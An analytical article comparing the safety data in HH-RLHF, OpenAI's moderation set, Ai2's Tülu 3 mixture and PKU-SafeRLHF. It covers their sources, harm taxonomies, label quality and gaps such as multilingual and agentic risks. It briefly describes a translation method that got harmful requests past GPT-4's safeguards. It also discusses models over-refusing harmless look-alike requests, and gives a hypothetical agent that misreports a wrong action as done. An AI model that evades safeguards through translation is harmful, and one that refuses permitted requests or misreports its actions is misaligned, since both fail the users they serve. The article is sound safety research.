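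Careful curation also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers generated twice as many texts as they had labelled by hand. They mostly based the labels on the prompts, so if a prompt asked for something harmful, they labelled the result harmful without checking it. Adding these texts made the classifier worse.

### How much of this applies to the public file

OpenAI has published far less about the labels in its public file. Markov and colleagues say that the labels follow their taxonomy. They mention that their annotators labelled Common Crawl text for training, so the same workforce probably labelled the test texts. They do not say how many people labelled each text, or whether the calibration sessions and audits covered the file. They describe the check with two half-trained classifiers only for the training data.

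The researchers also don't explain how they chose the 1,680 texts. The active-learning procedure drew on production traffic, so they cannot have used it in the same form. *On Calibration* counts 31% of the texts as unsafe, about nine times the rate in random production traffic. The researchers therefore almost certainly sought out harmful texts, perhaps by searching Common Crawl with a classifier or by asking a language model to write them. If they searched with a version of their own classifier, the test set would contain too few of the harmful texts that the classifier misses, and the classifier's scores on it would be too high.

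## What is in the Tülu corpus, and where does its safety data come from?

The latest version of the Tülu corpus, Tülu 3, appeared in November 2024. It consists mainly of 939,344 prompts with answers for SFT and a smaller collection of preference pairs for DPO. About 12% of the SFT prompts come from three safety datasets. Language models wrote most of these safety prompts and nearly all of the refusals, whereas paid workers wrote the prompts in HH-RLHF.

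### From Tülu 1 to Tülu 3

The Tülu corpus is a blend of other datasets, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) named it after a cross between two species of camel. Tülu 1 and Tülu 2 appeared in 2023. Tülu 3 still includes some of their sources, such as OpenAssistant, a set of chats written by volunteers, and FLAN v2, a large compilation of older language-processing tasks.

Neither of the 2023 versions, Tülu 1 and Tülu 2, seems to have had dedicated safety data. Lambert and colleagues mark the datasets in Tülu 3 that had already supplied prompts to Tülu 1 or 2. The three safety sets are unmarked, as expected, since they all date from 2024. An earlier mixture might have included another safety set that Ai2 later dropped, but test scores suggest otherwise. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the Tülu 2 mixture averaged 70.7 on Ai2's safety tests. A model of the same size trained on Tülu 3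 without the three safety sets averaged 74.7, and one trained on the full mixture averaged 93.1.

To build Tülu 3, the researchers trained a model on the Tülu 2 data, identified skills in which it trailed the best models, and assembled data for each of those skills. They then merged these collections, added or dropped datasets to improve the skills that still lagged, and cut down the largest sets. They also checked licences and excluded ShareGPT, a popular collection of conversations that people had shared online, because those people had not consented to the release of their conversations or their use in training. The researchers replaced it with WildChat, another large collection of real users' conversations with chatbots.

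### What the mixture contains

| Category | SFT prompts | Share | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% | Problems written by GPT-4o |
| Programming | 142,275 | 15.1% | Evol CodeAlpaca |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12.4% | WildChat |
| Safety and noncompliance | 110,983 | 11.8% | WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11.2% | FLAN v2 |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 10.6% | Aya |
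| Precise instruction-following | 29,980 | 3.2% | Requests written by GPT-4o |

The safety category consists of 10,983 prompts from CoCoNot, 50,000 from WildJailbreak and 50,000 from WildGuardMix. Ai2 researchers had worked on all three datasets, so any harms that the institute overlooked could easily be missing from more than one of them.

The 11.8% is the share of prompts that come from safety datasets, not the share that are harmful. Many prompts in these datasets are deliberately harmless, to prevent over-refusal. Some harmful requests probably also come from outside these datasets, since WildChat's users sometimes made them.

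Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, had a language model tag almost every example in the SFT mixture. They found that 95% of the examples have a single turn, meaning one user message and one answer. Tülu 3 therefore probably has few examples of an assistant dealing with a user who pushes back after a refusal, as does HH-RLHF.

### CoCoNot: several reasons not to comply

CoCoNot covers more than safety. Brahman and colleagues built it around noncompliance, or not doing what a request asks, and sorted the reasons for it into five categories. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories and describes them roughly as follows. The examples are invented.

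| Category | What is wrong with the request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | It leaves out something the model needs to know | "How do I open it?" |
| Indeterminate | It is too ambiguous to have a definite answer | "Is my front door better than hers?" |
| Unsupported | It needs an ability the model lacks | "Go next door and check that I locked up." |
| Humanizing | It treats the model as a person | "When did you last lock yourself out?" |
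| Unsafe | It asks for something harmful | "How do I get into my neighbour's house while she's away?" |

Only the last request should be refused on safety grounds. A good reply to the first would ask what the person wants to open, and a good reply to the fourth would explain that a language model has no front door. The 10,983 CoCoNot prompts therefore make the safety category look slightly larger than it is. Without them, the category would be 10.6% of the mixture.

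CoCoNot also has contrastive prompts to prevent over-refusal. For example, "What should I do if I lock myself out?" shares most of its words with the humanizing example, but a model can answer it.

Lambert and colleagues say that their noncompliance and safety prompts come partly from existing datasets, including WildChat, and partly from OpenAI's GPT models.

### WildJailbreak: direct and disguised requests

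Dziri (2024) announced WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix together in *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* in June 2024. WildJailbreak contains 262,000 prompts with answers, all synthetic. According to *WildTeaming at Scale*, the paper that introduced the dataset, very few public datasets existed for training models to withstand disguised requests. Developers of leading models kept such data private even when they released the models.

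The dataset contains direct and disguised requests, each in harmful and harmless versions. Without the harmless disguised requests, a model could learn to refuse any elaborately worded prompt, including a novelist's long and harmless description of a plot.

Ai2 used 50,000 of the 262,000 examples in Tülu 3, or about 19%.

### WildGuardMix: guard-model data put to a new use

Ai2 created WildGuardMix to train WildGuard, a guard model that judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether an answer is harmful, and whether an answer is a refusal. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *WildGuard* why the last two need separate labels. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), a correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so only a refusal label tells them apart.

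The training part has 86,759 examples, more than half of which are prompts without an answer. Ai2 used 50,000 prompts from it as demonstrations for Tülu 3.

Most of the prompts are synthetic. The researchers started from 13 types of harm in four groups:

- Privacy: sensitive information about organizations, private information about individuals, and copyright violations.
- Misinformation: false or misleading claims, and claims that cause material harm.
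- Harmful language: stereotypes and discrimination, violence, hate speech and other toxic language, and sexual content.
- Malicious uses: cyberattacks, fraud and other illegal activities, encouragement of unethical or unsafe acts, and mental-health crises or over-reliance on the model.

The request for help with the neighbour's lock would fit under illegal activities, although it has no category in the OpenAI moderation set.

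For each type of harm, the researchers listed narrower topics by hand, such as body shaming under stereotypes. They gave GPT-4 a topic and a definition and had it write specific, realistic requests that a model should refuse. Software then removed near-duplicates.

GPT-4 also wrote two kinds of harmless look-alikes. Some only sound dangerous, such as a question about the safest way to strike a match or a request for Captain Ahab's social security number. The researchers based these on ten categories from XSTest, a public test of over-refusal whose categories include words with two meanings, figures of speech and the privacy of fictional characters. The others deal with sensitive subjects that are safe to discuss. Finally, the researchers used the software behind WildJailbreak to make disguised versions of both harmful and harmless prompts.

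Adding together the synthetic prompts with and without answers gives these totals:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 16,513 | 6,017 |
| Disguised | 15,778 | 15,750 |

The disguised prompts are split almost evenly between harmful and harmless, but the direct ones include nearly three harmful requests for every harmless one. The rest of Tülu 3 contains hundreds of thousands of ordinary direct requests, so a model is unlikely to learn to refuse direct requests in general. But an ordinary request such as a geometry problem looks nothing like a harmful one, so it does little to teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

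### Prompts from people

A smaller part of WildGuardMix comes from people. It includes 1,888 prompts by real users of chatbots, half of them harmful and half harmless according to OpenAI's moderation service. Another 9,491 come from Anthropic's data:

- 6,000 harmless prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF;
- 149 from its harmlessness part;
- 3,099 HH-RLHF prompts that had already been part of another safety dataset, Aegis, about two-thirds of them harmful;
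- 243 from the red-teaming transcripts, by way of a further dataset.

Tülu 3 therefore almost certainly contains some prompts that Anthropic's workers wrote for HH-RLHF. If Ai2 drew its 50,000 prompts evenly from WildGuardMix, several thousand of them would come from HH-RLHF. This overlap matters to anyone who wants to train on one dataset and test on the other. WildGuardMix includes these prompts without their original answers, so the overlap does not bring HH-RLHF's bad answers into Tülu 3.

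### What people checked

Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 label the synthetic prompts and answers, then had human annotators label 500 of them. GPT-4's labels matched the annotators' majority label on 82–95% of these items, depending on the question. The researchers considered this audit unnecessary for the prompts from real users and from Anthropic's data.

The WildGuard researchers checked the test part of WildGuardMix more closely than the training part. Three annotators judged each of 1,725 prompt-answer pairs, and the majority decided each label. The researchers then inspected the cases where GPT-4 disagreed with the majority label. Tülu 3 uses prompts only from the training part, so it does not benefit directly from these checks.

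Even the 500-item audit applies only partly to Tülu 3. Two of its three questions concerned the answers, which Ai2 replaced before adding the prompts to Tülu 3. Only the labels for harmful prompts still apply, and a demonstration does not include them.

### Who wrote the answers

Lambert and colleagues generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model such as GPT-4o had written it. If a prompt had no answer, or one from a weaker model, they had GPT-4o write a new one, as they did for WildGuardMix. WildJailbreak's original answers were also synthetic, so its answers in the corpus are model-written whether Ai2 kept or replaced them. The researchers wrote answers by hand for only 24 prompts, all in the general category.

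If GPT-4o refused to explain how to open the neighbour's lock, or gave general advice about locks and suggested calling a locksmith, the new model learns to do the same. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to follow OpenAI's policy on what to decline, how much to explain and when to offer an alternative. A model trained on Tülu 3 picks up much of that policy by imitation, although Ai2 did not write it. The policy is also hard to inspect, because the dataset contains only the decisions, not the rules behind them.

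The researchers filtered out empty answers and answers that contained information about models or their developers. The second filter keeps the new model from introducing itself as an OpenAI product, but the remaining answers still reflect OpenAI's judgement about what to refuse.

Neither filter checks whether an answer suits its prompt. If GPT-4o answered a harmful request or refused a harmless look-alike, that answer could become a training example. When Rao and colleagues collected answers for WildGuardMix, language models often refused harmless prompts that needed careful reading. To get enough helpful answers, they had to add a note saying that the request was harmless and asking the model to comply. Their models were mostly smaller and older than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o may have wrongly refused less often.

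Using a strong model also has a large advantage, because GPT-4o can write tens of thousands of clear refusals in a consistent style, each with a reason and an alternative. Such refusals are rare in HH-RLHF's red-teaming data. Having people write the refusals would have been expensive for Ai2, and the writers would have needed a policy to follow.

### How Ai2 made the preference pairs

After SFT, Ai2 trained the model with DPO on preference pairs. Lambert and colleagues adapted their method from UltraFeedback, an earlier preference dataset whose labels also came from a language model:

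1. They selected prompts, including some from the SFT mixture and some new ones.
2. For each prompt, they collected answers from four models, drawn at random from a pool of open and commercial models. For some prompts, one answer came from the Tülu 3 model as it stood after SFT, so that training could correct its own habits.
3. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.
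4. They averaged the four ratings. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random answer with a lower average became the rejected one.

Harmlessness is not among the four qualities. Here is how the judge might rate four answers to the question about the neighbour's lock, with invented numbers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
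|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate lock-picking tip | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| A refusal that suggests ringing the neighbour | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| "I can't help with that." | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.00 |
| An inaccurate lock-picking tip | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.50 |

With these ratings, the accurate tip becomes the chosen answer, and the rejected answer has a two-in-three chance of being a refusal. DPO would then make the model more likely to help the burglar, undoing some of what it learned in SFT.

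The ratings could also be quite different, because GPT-4o has had safety training and might rate a polite refusal as the most helpful reply to a burglar. If it gave the refusal in the second row 5 for both helpfulness and instruction-following, that answer would win with an average of 5.00. Harmlessness can therefore affect the labels, but only through how the judge interprets the other four qualities. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2 during the DPO stage, though the lack of a harmlessness criterion is only one possible cause.

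In Tülu 3, a harmful answer could be chosen because it was useful and accurate. This is almost the reverse of the red-teaming task in HH-RLHF, where a useless answer could be chosen simply because it was harmless.

The rejected answer is picked at random, so in the table above it could score 1 point below the chosen answer or more than 2. As in HH-RLHF, the pair doesn't record the size of the gap.

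Ai2 could have used Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B as the judge instead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and got nearly the same scores. Lambert and colleagues compared five judges, including these two, on the same 10,000 prompts. The models trained on GPT-4o's ratings averaged 57.3 across all tests and scored 62.7 on safety, while those trained on Llama's ratings averaged 57.2 and scored 62.8 on safety. The researchers chose GPT-4o because it was cheaper, faster and easier to use.

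### How many preference pairs concern safety?

The published figures don't make clear how many safety prompts were used in DPO. Lambert and colleagues list 63,695 from the three safety sets, with 10,983 from CoCoNot and 26,356 from each of the other two. But their figures for all datasets add up to about 425,000, while the final preference mixtures for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models together contain only 354,192 distinct pairs. They also list 26,356 for a mathematics dataset, which may be a copying error.

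The make-up of the final mixtures suggests a much lower number. Neither mixture has a separate safety part, so prompts from the three safety sets would have to be among the 116,355 pairs that reuse SFT prompts. If Ai2 drew those prompts at random from the SFT mixture, about 14,000 pairs would come from the safety sets, or about 5% of the 271,409 pairs for the smaller model. That is less than half the safety sets' share of the SFT mixture.

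The researchers tried adding a separate set of CoCoNot pairs but left it out. The mixture with those pairs averaged 61.17 across all skills, compared with 62.27 for the best mixture they report from these experiments. The two mixtures also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show that the CoCoNot pairs lowered the average. But Ai2 selected mixtures mainly by average performance, and a dataset that improves only safety has little effect on an average of a dozen tests.

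Tülu 3 has one further training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. This stage uses mathematics problems and instructions with precise constraints, but no safety data.

### What Ai2 kept in later mixtures

Ai2 has continued to use the Tulu name, but for a research agent rather than a new version of the corpus. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, presents a small agent that Ai2 trained entirely in simulated search environments.

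The closest successor to the Tülu 3 data is Dolci, the post-training data for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) names Tülu 3 among the open datasets Dolci builds on. At least one of the three safety sets, CoCoNot, is still in use. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 training procedure, reprints the list of datasets, including 10,957 CoCoNot examples for SFT and 2,203 for DPO. That is only 26 fewer SFT examples than in Tülu 3, but the whole SFT mixture has grown to about 2.1 million examples, so CoCoNot's share has fallen from 1.2% to 0.5%.

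A later model from the institute probably uses much the same data. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports 2,153,716 SFT examples for its standard assistant and calculates the size of its reasoning data from the Olmo 3 set.

The answers also still depend on OpenAI's models. For Dolci, Ai2 replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. This can change what a model learns to refuse, even when the prompts stay the same.

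## Which risks do the datasets cover, and which do they miss?

The OpenAI moderation set has eight flags for harm, the WildGuardMix prompts in Tülu 3 cover 13 types of harm, and HH-RLHF has no list of harms, so comparing their coverage requires an outside list. MLCommons, a non-profit group of companies and universities that develops tests for AI, has published a suitable one in *AILuminate* (2025), which defines 12 hazards for testing general-purpose chatbots. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) makes a similar comparison between an earlier version of the list and 17 other taxonomies.

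The table below uses four marks:

- Labelled: the dataset has a flag for the hazard.
- Unlabelled: the dataset covers the hazard, but nothing in a record identifies it.
- Absent: the dataset's taxonomy has no place for the hazard. A few examples may have slipped in, but they would count as harmless.
- Unclear: the hazard could have got in through a broad category or a worker's free choice of topic, but the published descriptions don't mention it.

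The marks for the OpenAI set follow the definitions of its flags. Those for HH-RLHF follow the topics and example prompts that Chehbouni and colleagues found in the red-teaming data, and those for Tülu 3 follow the types of harm in WildGuardMix. None of the marks come from a search of the files, so an "unlabelled" cell does not show how many prompts involve that risk.

| Hazard | HH-RLHF | OpenAI moderation set | Tülu 3 |
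|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Unlabelled | Labelled (violence) | Unlabelled |
| Sex-related crimes | Unlabelled | Unlabelled (shares the general sexual flag) | Unclear |
| Child sexual exploitation | Unclear | Labelled (sexual/minors) | Unclear |
| Suicide and self-harm | Unclear | Labelled (self-harm) | Unlabelled |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Unclear | Absent | Unclear |
| Intellectual property | Unlabelled | Absent | Unlabelled |
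| Defamation | Unclear | Absent | Unclear |
| Nonviolent crimes | Unlabelled | Labelled in small part (harassment) | Unlabelled |
| Hate | Unlabelled | Labelled (hate) | Unlabelled |
| Privacy | Unlabelled | Absent | Unlabelled |
| Specialized advice | Unclear | Absent | Unclear |
| Sexual content | Unlabelled | Labelled (sexual) | Unlabelled |

The mapping matches categories by topic, but the two schemes can rate the same text differently. *AILuminate* assesses a chatbot's reply, which may describe a violent crime as long as it doesn't enable, encourage or endorse one. In a story, for example, one bank robber may urge another to go through with the robbery. The OpenAI flags apply to the text itself, even if it is fiction, so a text labelled 1 for violence may be acceptable under the AILuminate standard.

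### Ten clusters in HH-RLHF

Anthropic didn't give its red-teaming workers a definition of harm, so the prompts themselves are the best guide to what the workers tried. Chehbouni and colleagues turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped similar prompts with K-means clustering, which requires choosing the number of clusters in advance. They chose ten and named each one. The examples below paraphrase prompts from their audit, and the last column gives the closest hazard on the MLCommons list.

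| Cluster | Example | Closest hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Racist language | Whether Black people scare the assistant | Hate |
| Theft | What a shop wouldn't notice missing | Nonviolent crimes |
| Other illegal activities | How to make a fake vaccine card | Nonviolent crimes |
| Harmful pranks | How to get a dog high | Violent crimes, if this counts as animal abuse |
| Offensive language | Insults for someone with flabby arms | None |
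| Sexual content | A crude proposition to the assistant | Sexual content |
| Privacy | A senator's home address | Privacy |
| Violence | How to drug someone at a bar | Violent or sex-related crimes |
| Drugs | How to make ecstasy | Nonviolent crimes |
| Irrelevant | What noises dinosaurs made | None |

The "intellectual property" mark comes from a separate analysis of topics, in which digital piracy turned up as a subject of the red-teaming conversations.

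Ten clusters can show that a topic is common but not that one is missing, because k-means puts every prompt into some cluster, and a few dozen questions about suicide or nerve gas would disappear into a larger group. The cluster boundaries are also rough. The "irrelevant" cluster includes a "Hispanic word of the day" joke, which mocks an accent and arguably belongs under racist language. The table therefore marks five hazards in HH-RLHF as unclear rather than absent.

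The dataset also doesn't label severity, so the question about alphabet soup weighs as much in training as one about a violent crime. In tests, two models that each give bad answers to 5% of the prompts get the same score, even if one fails only on silly questions and the other only on questions about violence.

Chehbouni and colleagues object more broadly to what they call the "safety bundle". Leaking addresses and repeating stereotypes are different faults that may need different remedies and experts, yet HH-RLHF puts both under "harmless". They recommend tackling each problem separately, which is good advice for problems that need special knowledge. But much of the difficulty comes from the missing labels rather than the bundling itself. If each pair had a category label, a developer could split the dataset and train or test on one problem at a time.

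### What the OpenAI flags leave out

The five main categories of the OpenAI moderation set describe text that is offensive or disturbing in itself. Many other texts are harmful because of what someone can do with them. A polite phishing email gets a zero on all eight of the set's labels, as do a recipe for a home-made weapon, working malware, a stranger's bank details and a confident recommendation to stop taking insulin.

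The harassment flag covers a small part of nonviolent crime, because the MLCommons definition of that category includes threats and intimidation. No flag covers theft, fraud, drug offences, illegal arms or hacking, which make up most of the definition. Markov and colleagues say they made their taxonomy as comprehensive as they could, but they encourage others to add categories for their own uses.

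One experiment suggests that a filter with these categories can miss most unsafe content. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran several moderation tools on question-answer pairs covering 19 kinds of harm. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 5% of the unsafe pairs, although 96% of the pairs it flagged were unsafe. Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta with a broader taxonomy, caught 87% of the unsafe pairs.

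The missing categories probably explain only part of this gap, because the 19 kinds of harm include violence, insults and discrimination, which the OpenAI flags cover. The service may also have set a high threshold, or detected violent language more easily than calm instructions for violence. The test data came from the researchers' own dataset, so a different mix of harms would give a different figure. Even so, a developer who relied on such a filter to catch criminal advice would miss most of it.

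A guard model can also get a perfect score on the 1,680 public texts without being able to recognize fraud. If one of the web pages is a scam labeled 0 in all eight categories, a model that correctly flags it loses points for a false alarm.

### What Tülu adds

Tülu's safety prompts fill several of these gaps, because WildGuardMix covers cyberattacks, fraud, privacy and copyright. It also covers misinformation and over-reliance on the model, which are not on the MLCommons list.

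Misinformation and specialized advice are similar but separate hazards. Under the MLCommons standard, a chatbot may answer a medical, legal, financial or electoral question if it adds a disclaimer, and annotators do not check whether the answer is true. An answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug but suggests seeing a doctor would pass. A request to write a false article about the same drug would count as misinformation in WildGuardMix, with or without a disclaimer. The Tülu mixture must contain many ordinary health questions from WildChat, but nobody has reported how often the answers include a disclaimer, so the table marks specialized advice in Tülu as unclear.

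CoCoNot also covers harmless requests that a model should not simply carry out, such as those that omit information it needs. The table has no row for these because the MLCommons test checks only for hazardous replies. MLCommons accepts in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that a system could avoid every hazard while producing nothing useful, but considers such a system an outlier.

A developer can't easily pick out one kind of harm in Tülu. The 13 types of harm guided the writing of the WildGuardMix prompts, but each demonstration in Tülu contains only the prompt and the answer, without the type. To find the prompts about fraud, a developer would have to match Tülu's prompts to the original dataset or classify them again.

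### Datasets with categories and severity levels

Unlike the three datasets compared here, BeaverTails (2023) combines a broad list of harms with labels on each answer. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) reports that it has more than 333,000 question-answer pairs and 14 harm categories. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, annotators first checked each answer against all 14 categories and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared answers to the same question, judging helpfulness and harmfulness separately.

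BeaverTails is related to HH-RLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues trace it to Anthropic's red-teaming data, while Ji and colleagues say that its prompts came from the internet. Both accounts can be true because Anthropic's files are online. About 45% of the preferred answers in BeaverTails are harmful, close to the 43.7% that Chehbouni and colleagues found in HH-RLHF. In BeaverTails, each of these harmful answers has an "unsafe" label, so a developer can remove the pair or use it only to teach a model which answer is worse. HH-RLHF has no such labels, so someone has to read the answers to find the harmful ones.

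PKU-SafeRLHF is the successor to BeaverTails, with 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 19 harm categories. It adds three severity levels. Minor harm affects a person slightly, and they can deal with it alone. Moderate harm may break the law or cause a death, and the authorities or professionals need to intervene. Severe harm affects whole groups, and recovery takes national or international resources. About 72.5% of the unsafe pairs are moderate, and the rest split almost evenly between minor and severe.

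Here is how annotators might label two answers to the question about the neighbour's lock:

| | Answer A: a lock-picking tip | Answer B: "I can't help with that." |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsafe | Safe |
| Category | Economic crime | None |
| Severity | Moderate | None |
| More helpful? | Yes | No |
| Safer? | No | Yes |

HH-RLHF has separate helpfulness and red-teaming tasks. For a red-teaming pair, it records only which response the worker found more harmful. No pair has both judgements, so the dataset can't show where helpfulness and safety conflict. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a developer can see the conflict and decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

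### What the extra labels allow

The safety labels let a developer train a model to recognize that both answers in a pair are bad. In one HH-RLHF example, a user posing as a detective asks whom to frame for a murder and suggests a homeless man. The "rejected" reply proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well, while the "chosen" reply asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick instead. An ordinary reward model learns only that the chosen reply is better.

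Ji and colleagues train a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a separate cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model learns from the comparison between two answers, $a$ and $b$, but also from whether each one is harmful. Its loss includes the terms

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_a\, C(a)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_b\, C(b)\big),$$

where $C$ is the cost that the model gives an answer, and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one. If both replies to the detective have a cost of $-1$, these terms add 2.63 to the loss. If both have a cost of $+1$, they add only 0.63. Training therefore pushes both costs above zero, even though one reply is worse than the other. Zero becomes a boundary between safe and unsafe, which a reward model trained only on comparisons doesn't have. When people graded answers for safety, the boundary between their safe and unsafe grades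 matched the zero point of the cost model well.

The assistant then learns to seek a high reward while keeping the cost low. The researchers compared this method with ordinary RLHF on a single overall preference, using three small Llama-based models. Each trained model was compared with its own starting point. With separate judgements, the second model won 94.0% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 87.4% on helpfulness, against 88.6% and 84.3% with a single preference. Separate judgements gave higher win rates for all three models on both measures, although the lead on harmlessness was only 0.4 points for one of them. The training algorithm differed along with the labels, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

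A service could use severity labels to let a minor case through with a warning, block a moderate one and send a severe one to a human reviewer. The researchers trained a guard model to predict the levels, and it was right 85% of the time overall. But it labeled only 47% of minor harms as minor and 64% of severe harms as severe, so it would be an unreliable way to decide which cases need a human.

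More categories also don't guarantee better coverage. The 19 categories overlap, especially economic crime and white-collar crime. None is specifically about suicide or self-harm, which appear only indirectly, for instance as possible results of psychological harm. Child exploitation has no category of its own and appears as an example of severe sexual content.

Some of the categories also reflect political choices. "Endangering national security" includes splitting the country, and the examples of severe harm include inciting and organizing regional independence. A medium-sized protest without a permit can count as moderate harm to public order. One sample prompt asks how to promote a political movement for the independence of Texas, which people in many countries would consider an ordinary political question. A developer who trains on these labels without reading the definitions could produce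 a model that refuses to help with lawful politics.

### Languages other than English

HH-RLHF comes from US workers, and only about 4% of the texts in the OpenAI set are in a language other than English. Markov and colleagues note that about 5% of their classifier's training data was non-English, and that they had not rigorously tested the classifier on such text. Much of their data also came from a US context. For example, their definition of illegal sexual acts mostly follows US law.

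Tülu 3's safety prompts appear to be in English. More than a tenth of its prompts are in its multilingual category, but these teach general skills, so a model trained on the mixture may learn to answer in a language without being trained on any refusals in that language. PKU-SafeRLHF also focuses on English.

Safety training doesn't carry over reliably from one language to another. Zaghouani and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to put harmful English requests into languages with little training data. The translations got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. But a separate study of ten languages found that all four models tested gave more unsafe answers in other languages than in English.

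Safety test data in languages other than English has been slow to appear. Albanian has about 7.5 million speakers, but its first public safety dataset appeared only in 2026. Zaghouani and colleagues had the prompts written directly in Albanian because translated English prompts miss harms that depend on local culture. The 2,951 prompts cover 11 categories, including family life and pressure at school, which are not in the table above. However, the prompts are in standard Albanian, so they largely leave out the dialects and slang in which people often express abuse. MLCommons has also expanded its safety test beyond English, but it lists only French and Chinese as additional languages.

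### Long conversations

HH-RLHF is the only one of the three datasets in which multi-turn conversations are normal, though Chehbouni and colleagues count an average of only 2.3 turns before the two answers. Most of Tülu's examples have a single turn, and the OpenAI set contains standalone texts.

Short records miss requests that become harmful only when combined. A burglar could ask on Monday how a particular lock works, on Tuesday how a particular alarm detects movement, and on Wednesday how to tell whether a house is empty. Each question has innocent uses. To learn when such a series of questions is suspicious, a model needs examples that contain all three, along with examples in which an anxious homeowner asks the same things.

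Other harms build up slowly, such as a lonely user's growing dependence on a chatbot. WildGuardMix includes over-reliance as a type of harm, but one prompt can't show how a habit develops over weeks.

The table can't show this gap, because the MLCommons test has it too. *AILuminate* covers only single exchanges of one prompt and one reply, and leaves out the cumulative effects of repeated conversations. MLCommons also excludes bias from its hazards, reasoning that detecting it takes a longer context or repeated interactions.

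### Expert knowledge of weapons

The table has a row for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none of the three datasets has a category for them. HH-RLHF or Tülu may well include some prompts on the subject, since a crowd worker can type "How do I make nerve gas?" and GPT-4 can write a hundred variations. Such prompts teach a model to refuse obvious requests, but do little to prepare it for a technical question from someone with a chemistry degree, who may never mention a weapon.

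Under the MLCommons guidelines, a chatbot may give generic information that anyone could find, unless the user shows malicious intent. It must not help with dangerous acts by going beyond common knowledge, for example by combining public facts into a plan of action. An annotator without training in the field can't tell whether an answer goes beyond common knowledge or is simply wrong and wouldn't work.

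Ordinary annotation tends to remove cases that require expert knowledge. Under the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, annotators classify a question as unmarkable if it requires expertise in a subject such as physics or computer science. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that specialized fields involve risks outside their 19 categories, and that covering those risks would require experts.

Public release makes expert questions about weapons harder to cover. A preference pair needs a rejected answer, and a realistic one for such a question would be a set of working instructions. Demonstrations avoid that problem because they contain only the refusal, but a collection of precise technical questions could still reveal which steps matter. Public datasets will probably always be weak in this area, and developers need private data and outside specialists to fill the gap.

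### Actions by models that use tools

All three datasets consist of text, and their labels and preferences concern its content, but an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) can also cause harm through its actions. Suppose an assistant controls the smart locks in a block of flats, and a resident writes, "Please let the dog walker in at three." The assistant replies, "Done!" but opens the neighbour's door by mistake. Neither message contains anything to flag, and a worker comparing replies would have no reason to prefer a refusal.

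A useful record of this case would have to include the doors the assistant could open, the resident's permissions, the command the assistant sent and what happened next. It would also need to show better choices, such as checking the flat number or asking for confirmation. HH-RLHF and the OpenAI set have no fields for any of this. Tülu's conversations could contain tool commands written as text, but none of its three safety sets focuses on them.

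Some of Tülu's noncompliance data may become misleading when a model gets tools. CoCoNot includes requests that a text-only model can't fulfil, and trains the model to explain that it lacks the ability. "I can't check whether your door is locked" is the right answer from a chatbot, but it is false from an assistant connected to smart locks, which needs to consider whether the user has the right to know.

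The MLCommons list does not cover risks from agents' actions, because its 12 hazards concern the content of a reply. MLCommons said it planned tests for agents and would announce a timeline in 2025.

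## How reliable are the labels?

A label can mislead in three ways. Suppose a worker has to pick the more harmful of two replies to the question about the neighbour's lock, and one is a refusal and the other a lock-picking tip. If the worker clicks on the refusal by accident, that is a random error. If the worker clicks on every refusal because they find all curt replies harmful, the error is systematic and pushes many labels in the same direction. An accurate label can also mislead. If both replies are lock-picking tips and the worker correctly picks the worse one, a developer might wrongly assume that the other is safe.

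### Random error

Suppose 90% of people would prefer the refusal to the tip, and workers record the opposite of what they think 20% of the time. The refusal is then preferred in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly learns a score gap of log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, instead of the log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, it would learn from labels without errors. The errors roughly halve the gap, but the refusal still scores higher.

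In general, if a share $p$ of people prefer an answer and a share $e$ of labels are flipped, the data show a share $p'$, where

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Developers often tolerate noisy labels because the majority still favors the same answer as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the standard assumption that each label is a noisy sample of one stable preference, and that enough labels will approximate that preference. In the example, though, the labels settle at 74% however many the developer collects. Extra data helps preserve the order of the two answers but doesn't correct the size of the gap between them.

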